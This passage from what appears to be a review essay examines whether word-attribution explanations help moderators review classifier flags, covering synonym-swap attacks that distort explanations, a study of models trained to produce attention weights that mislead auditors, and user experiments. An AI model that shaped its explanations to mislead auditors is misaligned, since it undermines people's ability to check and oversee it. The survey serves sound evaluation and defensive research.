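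Three groups nevertheless did something similar with text. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues attacked gradient size, Integrated Gradients and attention weights on five datasets of news and reviews (*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, 2022). Sinha, Chen and colleagues attacked Integrated Gradients and LIME on film reviews and news (*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, 2021). Burger, Chen and Le attacked LIME on film reviews, descriptions of symptoms and short texts about gender (*Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, 2023). None of the three groups tested SHAP.

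The three procedures are similar. A program replaces one word at a time with a near-synonym of the same part of speech, looking for the replacements that change the explanation most while keeping the predicted label the same. All three groups check that the meaning is preserved by using a model to turn the original and altered sentences into lists of numbers, then comparing the lists.

#### How similar the reworded texts are

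This check allows noticeable changes. In the first example from Ivankay and colleagues, who call their changes imperceptible, a headline about Romanians pitching a base to Rumsfeld becomes one about Clinton. The attributions before and after the change had a correlation of −0.07, while the classifier's confidence that the headline was world news fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. Their program's most frequent replacement for "movie" is "cinematographic". A moderator would notice such changes and might find the post odd enough to reread.

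The label can also stay the same while the classifier's confidence drops sharply. Sinha and colleagues changed "a sometimes tedious film" in three steps to "a occasionally exasperating flick". The classifier labeled every version negative, but its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57. In moderation, a drop that large would matter because it could move a post to a different queue or below a threshold. But RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 with up to four words changed, so the score can also stay stable.

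#### How much of the change is due to the attack

Any rewording changes an explanation somewhat, so a fair test compares the attack's rewordings with ones that nobody selected for their effect. Sinha and colleagues report results for both. The table shows the rank correlation between the original and new attributions for DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on film reviews. A value of 1 would mean the ranking stayed the same.

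| Share of words changed | Integrated Gradients, attack | Integrated Gradients, random choice | LIME, attack | LIME, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 30–40% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

When the text has few changes, more than half of the loss in correlation occurs even if nobody picks the most damaging version. This is a problem for explanations in general, because ordinary users often reword things, but it also makes the attack seem less effective.

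Burger and colleagues also measured how much LIME's explanations vary when the text doesn't change. They consider the 500 samples per explanation that Sinha and colleagues used far too few. Their own attack is also more restricted. It can change at most about 10% of the words, or three words if that is more, and it can't change the most important ones. For BERT on film reviews, 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five when they reran LIME on the same text, compared with 80% after random replacements and 72% after the attack. The attack therefore pushed roughly half a word more per text out of the top five than rerunning LIME or replacing words at random did. Some texts were much easier to manipulate than others, but a typical reviewer would still see about four of the same five words.

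They also ran the only one of these tests on hate speech, using 300 tweets that a classifier had flagged, though not necessarily correctly. After the attack, an average of 78% of LIME's top two words stayed in the top two. They do not report how much LIME's explanations of these tweets vary without an attack, so it is unknown how much of the change the attack caused.

In the paper's example, the attack replaced "think" with "thinking", a word that was already in the tweet. "Thinking" rose from fifth place to first, and "liberals" fell from first to second, where it would still be brightly coloured. LIME treats all occurrences of a word as one feature and deletes them together, so "thinking" may really have more effect now that it appears twice.

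#### What the writer would need to know

These programs can try thousands of wordings and check the explanation of each. Burger and colleagues' attack took several minutes per text on a graphics card. People who post comments don't usually see the moderator's highlights, which they would need to run such an attack.

A writer could prepare the wording on a different model and hope that it works on the platform's. Ivankay and colleagues found that rewordings prepared for one model or explainer did disturb others, though much less than a direct attack did. In some cases, with about a tenth of the words changed, these rewordings lowered the correlation by about 0.4 more than random synonyms did. For images, *eXIAA* (2025) reduces what an attacker needs by using a single change based on another image's explanation, and it suggests that the approach could extend to text.

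It is also a bit doubtful that a writer would want to make this attack. The classifier still flags the post, and someone who can reword it freely would presumably prefer to avoid the flag altogether. The attack helps the writer only if the reviewer trusts the colours enough to overturn a correct flag because of them.

### A bad explainer or a fickle model?

Ivankay and colleagues conclude from their results that the explanations aren't faithful. They argue that two texts with the same meaning and the same prediction should have the same explanation, so if the explanation changes, the explainer must be faulty.

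Ju and colleagues reject this argument because a neural network can process two texts differently, even when they look alike to people, and still give them the same label. With only two labels, even a model that assigned them at random would give both texts the same label half the time. If the model relies on different words in each text, a faithful explanation has to change too.

They backed this up with an experiment that used no attribution method. They built a two-stage classifier. The first stage picks some of the words in a text (20% for film reviews) and passes only these to the second stage, which decides the label, so they knew exactly which words each decision could have depended on. They then searched for synonym replacements that kept the label the same but led the first stage to pick different words.

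With 10% of the words replaced, the overlap between the old and new selections was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with synonyms counted as the same word. For 31.8% of the film reviews, the attack produced a version in which the two selections had no words in common. With 20% replaced, this share rose to 50.5%. The model was relying on different words after the change, so an explainer that reported the same words both times would have been wrong.

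A classifier that must select a fifth of the words may be less stable than an ordinary one, which can use them all. Still, the result shows that an unstable attribution doesn't prove the explainer is unfaithful. The clearest evidence against an explainer comes from Burger and colleagues' repeat runs of LIME. The model and the text were the same each time, so LIME's sampling must have caused the explanations to differ.

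When an attack changes the text, an analyst can check the explanations by removing the corresponding word from each version and comparing how much the scores fall. Suppose "I hate women" and "I detest women" are both flagged, but the explainer highlights the verb only in the first. If removing the verb lowers both scores by the same amount, the explainer has probably missed the verb's effect in the second post. If it lowers only the first score, the model treats the two posts differently and the explainer is right to show that. The second result should worry a platform more, because two people who wrote the same thing would be flagged for different reasons, and a better explainer wouldn't fix that.

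Ju and colleagues suggest making the model itself more robust, for instance by training it on altered texts, and leaving out predictions with low confidence. Sinha and colleagues tested a version of BERT trained against word-swapping attacks. With up to 10% of words changed in film reviews, its rank correlation for Integrated Gradients was 0.53, lower than for DistilBERT or RoBERTa. These are different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, but it provides no evidence that making predictions more robust also makes explanations more robust.

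#### A defence with a guarantee

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a stronger kind of protection for classifiers that combine the verdicts on many random fragments of a text. It computes the attributions from those verdicts. It can then certify, with 99% confidence by default, at least how many of the words an attacker changed will be among those the explanation reports as important. The guarantee gets weaker as the attacker changes more words and stronger as the explanation reports more words.

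The attribution adds less than half a second, but the classifier it depends on is slow. By default, it uses 10,000 fragments per text, each with 80% of the features dropped. Classifying these one at a time would take 83 seconds with the small safety classifier timed earlier, and almost ten minutes with the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. The design also seems a poor fit for posts that are unsafe only because of a single slur. About a fifth of the fragments would contain the slur, so if the classifier takes a majority vote, it could easily label the post safe.

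### Whether people fall for it

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, tested whether people believe manipulated explanations. They altered a text classifier's explanations and showed them to some of the 200 participants in an experiment. The altered explanations could fool people, but software was better at detecting them. With enough knowledge of the subject, trained detectors recognized even seemingly minor alterations with more than 80% accuracy. Without that knowledge, it was still possible to find inconsistencies between the explanations and the model.

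In a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), *How do I fool you?*, misleading explanations led even specialists in the field where the model would be used to trust a model they had reason to distrust. Such explanations can match the model's outputs closely and still leave out its biases, much as the interventional attributions did for Frye and colleagues' retrained income model.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) suggests why misleading explanations can be persuasive. It describes training models to produce attention weights that would mislead an auditor, and people found some of the resulting explanations more believable. An honest explainer has to show the words the model used, even if they look silly, but an attacker can choose words that look sensible.

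These studies are about belief and trust, which may not determine a moderator's decision. A moderator could distrust the highlights and still uphold a wrong flag out of haste, or believe them and overturn it because the policy plainly doesn't apply. Apparently, no one has published an experiment that tries any of these attacks on a live review queue.

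## Experiments in which people judge texts with attributions shown

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) ran the experiment that most resembles a moderator's review queue. They asked 480 crowdworkers to judge comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Some saw a model's prediction, some saw highlighted words, some saw both and some saw neither. People who saw the prediction answered correctly 52.5% of the time without highlights and 52.4% of the time with them.

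### Toxic comments and an unreliable model

Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so Carton and colleagues first had 54 people rate each of 96 comments and used the share who found a comment toxic as the correct answer. The 480 participants then each saw 48 of the comments and guessed whether each comment's share was under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or over 75%. Random guesses would be right a quarter of the time. Participants earned $1.25 plus five cents for each correct answer.

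The model normally picked the right one of these four ranges for 86% of comments. The researchers wanted people to have plenty of mistakes to catch, so they chose comments on which the model was right only half the time according to the dataset's original labels. By the new ratings, it was right on 37.5% of them. The instructions warned participants that the model was "not entirely reliable".

The highlights came from the model itself, not from SHAP. One part of the model selected words, and the other made the prediction from those words alone. Training encouraged the model to select everything toxic, so comments it classified as harmless had little or no highlighting. Carton and colleagues also tried two simpler displays. One highlighted only the most telling passage, and the other highlighted words that a basic word-counting classifier associates with toxicity, whatever the context.

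| What people saw | Correct answers | Agreement with the model | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
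| Prediction and one passage | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

Seeing the model's prediction made people agree with it more, whether it was right or wrong. Highlights did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Adding highlights to the prediction cut the average time per comment from 11.9 to 9.95 seconds, which would save a team about an hour and 40 minutes on the 3,200 flagged tweets in the earlier example. But people who saw only the comment took about as long as people who saw the prediction and highlights, so the highlights only offset the time that showing the prediction had added.

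Showing highlights without the model's prediction also led people to miss more toxic comments and mistake fewer harmless ones for toxic. Carton and colleagues suggest that people focused on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere.

Whether highlights are worth showing depends on how many posts in the queue are toxic. If half of 1,000 posts are toxic, these error rates would mean 23 fewer harmless posts removed and about 39 more toxic ones left up. If only 50 are toxic, which is closer to the rate for flagged tweets, reviewers would remove 44 fewer harmless posts and miss four more toxic ones. Highlights would then be an improvement unless a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a wrongful removal. But reviewers may well make errors at different rates when toxic posts are rare. The shifts were also smaller, and could be due to chance, when the prediction was shown, as it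 would be in a real queue.

One finding hints that highlights might reduce overreliance. People who saw highlights agreed with the model somewhat less often when it predicted that a comment was toxic, and more often when it predicted that a comment was harmless. Reviewers see only flagged posts, so the first effect is the relevant one. It would help them reject wrong flags, but it could also lead them to overturn correct ones.

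The simple keyword display did about as well as the full one, so a word list might be enough for a platform that only wants faster reviews. This comparison is a bit weak, though, because the model rated roughly half the comments as harmless and no version highlighted much in those.

Carton and colleagues chose enough participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy. That implies a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points either way, so highlights could still have a small effect. Participants were also guessing what most people would think, without a policy to apply or the surrounding conversation to read. The highlights were all-or-nothing, unlike the graded colours of a SHAP display.

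### SHAP explanations for alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested SHAP with 159 students, from undergraduates to PhD level. The data was tabular rather than text, but like a moderator reviewing flags, each participant saw only cases that a classifier had marked as positive and had to decide which of these alerts were correct.

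In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates reviewed alerts from a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw the model's confidence score and five facts about the person. They answered, then saw the same case again with its SHAP values and could change their answer. Accuracy was 0.59 before and 0.61 after, a difference that is not statistically significant.

A result like that can just mean that the experiment was too small. Weerts and colleagues therefore also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. They set the limit at five points in either direction, and the data ruled out anything larger. Their test statistics imply a gain of about 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 3.5. Participants also reported about the same mental effort with SHAP (4.8 out of 9) as without it (4.7).

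Sampling error, a common flaw in attributions, can't explain this result. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so the software could compute the SHAP values without it. The design could have hidden some of SHAP's benefit, since people may stick to an answer they have already given. But a second look at a case might improve answers even without SHAP, which would have made SHAP seem more helpful than it was.

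The second experiment avoided the repeated cases. Fifty-seven people judged predictions about whether Portuguese secondary school students would pass mathematics, based on 13 facts about each student. Half the participants saw SHAP values for one set of cases, and the other half saw them for the other set. Showing SHAP values again had no significant effect on accuracy, but this result is much less informative because its 95% interval runs from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6.

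Weerts and colleagues expected SHAP to help most when it matched common sense, or to reveal the model's mistakes when it didn't. They had other students estimate how much each fact should count, then compared these estimates with the SHAP values. The effect of SHAP did not depend detectably on how closely the estimates and values matched.

SHAP changed what people thought about. For one student, 2 of the 20 participants without SHAP mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of the 29 with it. For another, mentions of plans for higher education rose from 1 of 17 participants to 8 of 27. Attributions can therefore draw attention to facts that people would otherwise pass over, but in this case that did not measurably improve their decisions.

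Groups in the first experiment mentioned the confidence score more than any other evidence except the facts of the case. They took an explanation as support for the prediction if it seemed sensible, and mentally adjusted the score if it seemed odd. This is risky because a model's confidence often doesn't match how often it is right, and a wrong alert may still come with a sensible-looking explanation. Cau and Spano analysed two experiments on loans and job applications and likewise found that the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor in both.

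### When the model knows more than the person

Highlights look more useful when the model is much better at the task than people are. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowdworkers to spot fake hotel reviews. Half came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers invented the rest. People do no better than chance at this task, while Lai and Tan's model was right 87% of the time.

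The model was linear, so each word had a fixed weight. The display highlighted the ten words with the largest weights but didn't show whether each weight was positive or negative. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. Highlights without the model's verdict improved participants' accuracy only slightly. Showing the verdict alone improved it by about 21% in relative terms, and also telling participants that the model was 87% accurate brought the improvement to about 46%. Showing the verdict with highlights worked about as well as showing it with the accuracy statement.

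That last result may mean that the highlights helped people see why a review was fake, or just that they made the model look competent. The second explanation seems quite likely, because people also trusted the model more even after a statement that its accuracy was low. If people start at 50%, a 46% relative improvement takes them to 73%. That is still well below what they'd get by copying the model every time, so anything that makes them agree with it more often will look helpful.

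Still, people followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they weren't just copying the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyzed earlier experiments and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive texts, but hardly helped them judge whether reviews were positive or negative. Most people can already tell an angry review from a happy one, so highlights add little. Moderation probably includes both kinds of task, since a reviewer can recognize a common insult without help but might not know a coded slur.

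### Professional fraud analysts

Two experiments at an online retailer used three professional fraud analysts rather than crowdworkers, who have little at stake and no experience. The analysts reviewed purchases that a model flagged as suspicious but not suspicious enough to block. Some moderation sites send borderline comments to people in much the same way.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, first gave the analysts only the details of each purchase, then added the model's score, and finally added an explanation listing the six most important features in red or green. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, whereas half of the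 purchases in the first experiment were fraudulent. They also let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague and used 500 purchases per condition instead of 200 or 300.

| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds | 2022: frauds caught | 2022: revenue lost to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 48.6% | 9.5% |
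| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 49.3% | 8.9% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 38.4% | 9.7% |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 38.7% | 11.6% |
| Details, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 29.9% | 9.7% |

The 2021 paper's tests found no significant difference in accuracy between the score alone and the score with an explainer, although the abstract claims that all the explainers improved accuracy. The figures seem to show that the score lowered the analysts' accuracy and SHAP restored it, but this apparent benefit did not recur in the second experiment. There, SHAP slowed the analysts down by 16 seconds per purchase and did not measurably improve their decisions.

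In the last two conditions, which are the most telling, Amarasinghe and colleagues showed the analysts explanations made of random features, or of irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts noticed that something was off and rated these explanations poorly, but their results were about as good as with the genuine explanations. Genuine explanations made them feel better informed but did not improve their decisions. They rated the information as high quality for 64% of purchases with SHAP, compared with 54% with the score alone.

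Accuracy is a poor measure here because an analyst who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the share of revenue lost to errors, assigning different costs to missed frauds and blocked customers. A moderation experiment would need a similar measure, with weights for wrongful removals and for abuse left up.

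The drop in frauds caught, from 49.3% to 38.4% with SHAP, isn't statistically significant, but it deserves attention because each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could easily miss a real difference of that size. The analysts also rejected fewer purchases with most kinds of explanation, and the figures for random and irrelevant features are similar. Similarly, in the toxicity experiment, highlights alone led people to miss more toxic comments. Any extra display may make people more lenient. But the analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, with explanations last, so their habits may have changed over time. The 2021 experiment also doesn't fit the pattern, since the share of frauds caught was slightly higher with SHAP than with the score alone.

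### Journalists, students and moderation dashboards

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (2024), Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues found that an AI's help improved crowdworkers' judgments of news more than journalists'. They showed 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists eight news items with truthfulness ratings from a simulated AI, which was deliberately wrong on two. One group saw only the rating, another also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw a written explanation. With the AI's help, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.82, while journalists' accuracy rose only from 0.88 to 0.89.

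Highlights made crowdworkers trust the AI more, but there is little sign that highlights made them more accurate. Crowdworkers with highlights were significantly less accurate than journalists with highlights. The gap was not significant with written explanations, which Schmitt and colleagues take as evidence that text helps lay people. That inference is shaky because each group had only eight to ten journalists, and the gap wasn't quite significant without any explanation either.

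When the AI was wrong, both groups followed it less, and the journalists resisted it more than the crowdworkers did. Trained moderators might therefore over-rely on the AI less than crowdworker experiments suggest, but they might also benefit less from explanations. The researchers picked the highlights by hand, so the experiment tested whether well-chosen highlights can help readers. It did not test whether SHAP would choose the same passages.

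*Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media*, by Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues, used SHAP heatmaps on hate speech in a dashboard that also showed the classifier's confidence and similar posts. Forty volunteers, mostly students, acted as moderators. In German, they agreed with the suggested label most often when they used the dashboard, in 76% of cases. In English, they agreed most often with AI labels that a person had revised.

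Geleta and colleagues conclude from the German result that explanations improve moderators' decisions. But the result measures how often people agreed with the classifier, not how often they were right. The German classifier was right on only 68% of its test posts, so the 76% figure could instead be a sign of overreliance, with people accepting more of its mistakes.

### How people misread highlights

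Attributions can also fail because people misunderstand what the colours mean. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) describes three experiments in which people saw a sentence with coloured words and rated how important a word was to the model. The researchers suspected that factors unrelated to the colour's strength would affect the ratings, such as a word's length, its position in the sentence or how positive or negative it sounds. A longer word has a larger coloured area, so if "gay" and "homosexual" have the same Shapley value, "homosexual" gets about three times as much red.

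*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports that word length distorts people's judgement. Their own experiment showed that the colour of neighbouring words also changes how important a word seems. The effect depends on whether the neighbour is to the left or the right, and on whether the two words form a phrase. A reviewer who looks at "hate women" may therefore not perceive two separate values of 0.50 and 0.40, even if the software has calculated and coloured them correctly. Jacovi and colleagues question whether displays should colour single words.

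Other highlights are easy to see but hard to understand. *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) studied words whose effect on a classifier of Amazon reviews was justified but looked wrong to people. "Problems" counts towards a positive review because happy customers write "no more problems". "Fit" counts towards a negative one because people mostly mention it when a product didn't fit.

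Without further help, participants correctly guessed half the time whether such a word was a positive or a negative sign, which is no better than chance. In only a quarter of cases, they both guessed correctly and agreed that the model should rely on the word. The 300 participants were divided into six groups. Those who saw how often the word occurred in positive and negative reviews did better, but they didn't find this information helpful or trustworthy on its own. The best results came from combining the numbers with example reviews or typical phrases.

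In moderation, a strange highlight such as "mexican" may well reveal a fault in the classifier, as it did in the Gab experiment described earlier. But a strange highlight can also be a good clue that the reviewer doesn't understand, and dismissing it may lead them to overturn a correct flag. People also readily invent reasons for highlights. Qu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers highlighted random words in reviews, and participants made up explanations for why those words mattered.

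### Recent studies and meta-analyses

In the largest recent summary, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People with an AI and explanations did better than people working alone. They did slightly better than people who had the AI's answer but no explanation, in a comparison covering 7,706 participants.

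Even the small gain may be an overestimate, because Haag found larger benefits in studies with a higher risk of bias. The effect did not differ significantly between explanations that highlighted features, showed similar examples or described what would change the answer. The average also covers very different tasks, including some where the AI is far better than people, so it is not a reliable forecast for a moderation queue.

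Explanations written by language models have not clearly made people more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the explanations increased people's reliance on the AI but not their average accuracy. People who saw only the prediction were already fairly good at telling when to follow it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), when the AI was wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing an explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%, a change that could be due to chance in such a small sample.

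### What a good experiment would need

A test of explanations needs a comparison group that sees the AI's output without them. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to an early study of SHAP in which five anaesthesiologists predicted dangerous drops in a patient's blood oxygen. They did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with neither, but no group had the model alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the explanations. A group without any AI is also useful, because it shows whether the system as a whole helps. In the toxicity experiment, people with no help had the highest accuracy, though the difference was not significant.

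The model's accuracy can decide the outcome before anyone takes part. Suppose highlights make people agree with the AI more often by an amount *d*, whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases and the decision is yes or no, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=d\,p-d\,(1-p)=d\,(2p-1)$$

If *d* is five points, accuracy rises by 3.7 points when the AI is right 87% of the time, as in the hotel experiment. It doesn't change when the AI is right half the time, and it falls by 4.5 points when only 5% of flags are right. People learn nothing from the highlights in any of these cases. Carton and colleagues chose a poor model partly to rule out this kind of false success, but this created an unusual situation that probably made participants more suspicious than real moderators would be.

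A condition with random highlights would show whether any benefit comes from the attribution's content or just from having colours on the screen. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varies correctness by degree, using chart heatmaps that overlap with the relevant region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and asks participants to predict the AI's answer. A version for moderation would have to measure reviewers' own decisions, because people who can predict what a classifier will do don't necessarily make better decisions with it.

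Most experiments also give people no chance to learn from feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) counted only ten studies that told participants during the main task how well they were doing. Moderators work with the same classifier for months and may hear about successful appeals, so they could learn that red highlighting on a group's name often means the flag is wrong. Users in Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system would similarly learn to distrust highlighted punctuation. An hour-long experiment on a crowdwork site can't show whether moderators learn this way.

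There seems to be no published experiment in which professional moderators reviewed a safety classifier's flags with and without SHAP highlights, with separate results for correct and incorrect flags. One reason may be the number of decisions required. If reviewers are right about 60% of the time, detecting a five-point change with 80% power takes roughly 1,500 decisions per group, and a two-point change takes about 9,400. Repeated decisions by the same person or about the same post provide less information, so the real numbers are higher. Where only 5% of flags are correct, getting 1,500 decisions about correct flags would require 30,000 flagged posts per group. Researchers could review fewer posts by including a larger share of correct flags, but the two fraud experiments suggest that changing this share can change the result.

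## Experiments with other kinds of reasons

A reviewer has to decide whether a post breaks the policy, and dividing the classifier's score among its words can't settle that. For the post "immigrants are parasites", SHAP could assign an accurate number to every word, but the reviewer would still have to work out which rule applies. Tags can identify the elements of the rule: "immigrants" is the target and a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" is a dehumanising comparison.

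Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested tags like these on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts in three blocks of 800. One block showed only the posts, one added the text of the rule each post supposedly broke, and one added tags. The researchers varied the order of the blocks and rotated the posts among them.

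The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the 18.14-second average, with no significant change in accuracy. On the 3,200 flagged tweets in the earlier example, that would save a little over an hour. Showing the text of the rule saved no time. Most moderators (80%) looked at it only when in doubt and 12% ignored it, which makes sense for people who already know the policy, but 60% used the tags consistently and 84% preferred them to the other displays.

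Nine moderators were significantly quicker with tags, thirteen showed no clear change and three were slower. The three slower moderators all had the tags in their first block, so they may just have been getting used to posts unlike the ones they normally review.

People wrote these tags, because the best published model for producing them had an F1 score of only 53% and Calabrese and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of correct explanations. They deliberately included some errors. Of the posts, 80% broke the policy and had correct tags, 10% broke it but had wrong tags, and 10% were harmless. The 1.34 seconds therefore reflects how much good reasons can help a reviewer, rather than how much a classifier's reasons would. The flags were also unusually accurate, with nine in ten correct, compared with fewer than one in twenty in the tweet example.

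The moderators made about 2,000 decisions on harmless posts with each display, and tags did not significantly change their accuracy on these either, which is somewhat reassuring about overreliance. But crowdworkers supplied the "correct" answers, and a professional moderator who disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.

### Tags made by software

*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger benefit from software-generated tags. GPT-4o tagged a set of training texts, and smaller models learned from these to mark the words in a post that mention a group and the words that express an intent, such as a threat. One hundred crowdworkers then judged about 63 posts each.

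| What people saw | Accuracy | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 67% | 27 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 40 |
| Classifier's probability | 71% | 32 |
| Random probability | 67% | 34 |

With intent tags, people were more accurate than the classifier, which was right 70% of the time. Random tags didn't help, so the benefit came from what the tags marked, not from the colours themselves. Group tags hardly helped either. This counts against highlighted words, because a biased classifier tends to react to words that name groups, such as "muslim" or "mexican". A faithful SHAP display for that classifier could look a lot like the group tags.

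However, an intent tag nearly states the verdict, because a post that contains a threat against a group is probably hateful. The accuracy figures also combine posts with right and wrong tags, so they don't show whether people noticed the tagger's mistakes. Five senior moderators selected the posts from the tagged set, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. That probably removed the most ambiguous cases and perhaps some of the worst tags.

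The tags also slowed the crowdworkers by six seconds, whereas the Snapchat moderators got faster. Plausibly, the crowdworkers were learning something from the tags, while the professionals only needed help locating what they would have found anyway.

### Explanations in sentences

Some hateful posts have no words worth highlighting. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a post that tells someone to let one of the boys carry a heavy object. In the paper's explanation, the target is women and the implied stereotype is that they are physically weak.

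In the experiment, 454 crowdworkers played moderator and chose one of four actions for each of 30 posts, from allowing it to blocking it. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless but looked toxic. The table shows how often people chose the right action.

| Explanation | All posts | Subtly toxic | Harmless but toxic-looking | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% |
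| Target group only | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% |
| Written by experts | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% |

Expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the subtly toxic posts and 7.7 on the harmless ones. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts but lowered it by 2.1 on the harmless ones, and overall accuracy was unchanged. People with any kind of explanation took about 15 seconds per post, compared with 10.6 without one. Even the target group's name, which is only a word or two, added about four seconds.

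GPT-3.5's main problem was missing the point of four of the ten subtly toxic posts. One post joked that in Alabama, a dating site and a genealogy site are the same website. GPT-3.5 explained this as a harmless joke about two unrelated sites, while the experts explained that it implies people from Alabama marry their relatives. Without an explanation, 55.4% of people judged the post correctly. With GPT-3.5's explanation, that share fell to 39.8%, and with the experts' explanation, it rose to 60.0%.

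Newer models make fewer such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 already explained eight of the ten subtly toxic posts correctly, so a current model would probably produce a gain larger than 2.4 points. But even when people had expert explanations for every post, and were scored only on whether they recognised a post as toxic, they were right about the subtly toxic ones just 64.1% of the time.

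#### Wrong reasons that persuade

Fluent writing can make an explanation helpful, but it can also make a wrong explanation persuasive. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, had GPT-3 explain both why each of 100 tweets was hateful and why it was not. In a survey, 2,400 people rated how hateful the tweets were on a scale from 1 to 5.

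| Explanation shown | Harmless tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both, side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

Reviewers of flagged posts mostly see explanations of why a post is hateful. On harmless tweets, such explanations raised the rating by about half a point. Participants found them more persuasive than correct explanations of why the same tweets were harmless (3.37 vs. 3.03 out of 5). Many of these tweets contained slurs that were acceptable in context, and it's easier to write a convincing paragraph about a slur than about its context.

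Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations caused people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. These are the tweets whose majority label differed from the one in an earlier round without explanations. Each round used different people, and only three rated each tweet, so some labels would have changed anyway. The shifts in the average ratings are stronger evidence.

Showing both explanations cancelled the shift but gave people much more to read. When GPT-3 reasoned step by step, the two explanations together averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 participants didn't scroll to the end. A moderator who spends 18 seconds on a post doesn't have time to read that much.

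#### Rewritten posts

A display can also show the reviewer a slightly edited post that the classifier would not flag. This approach did badly in the one direct comparison with highlighted words. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed 283 people 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate, half of them wrongly. Some participants saw LIME highlights, some saw edited versions of the tweets, and some saw neither.

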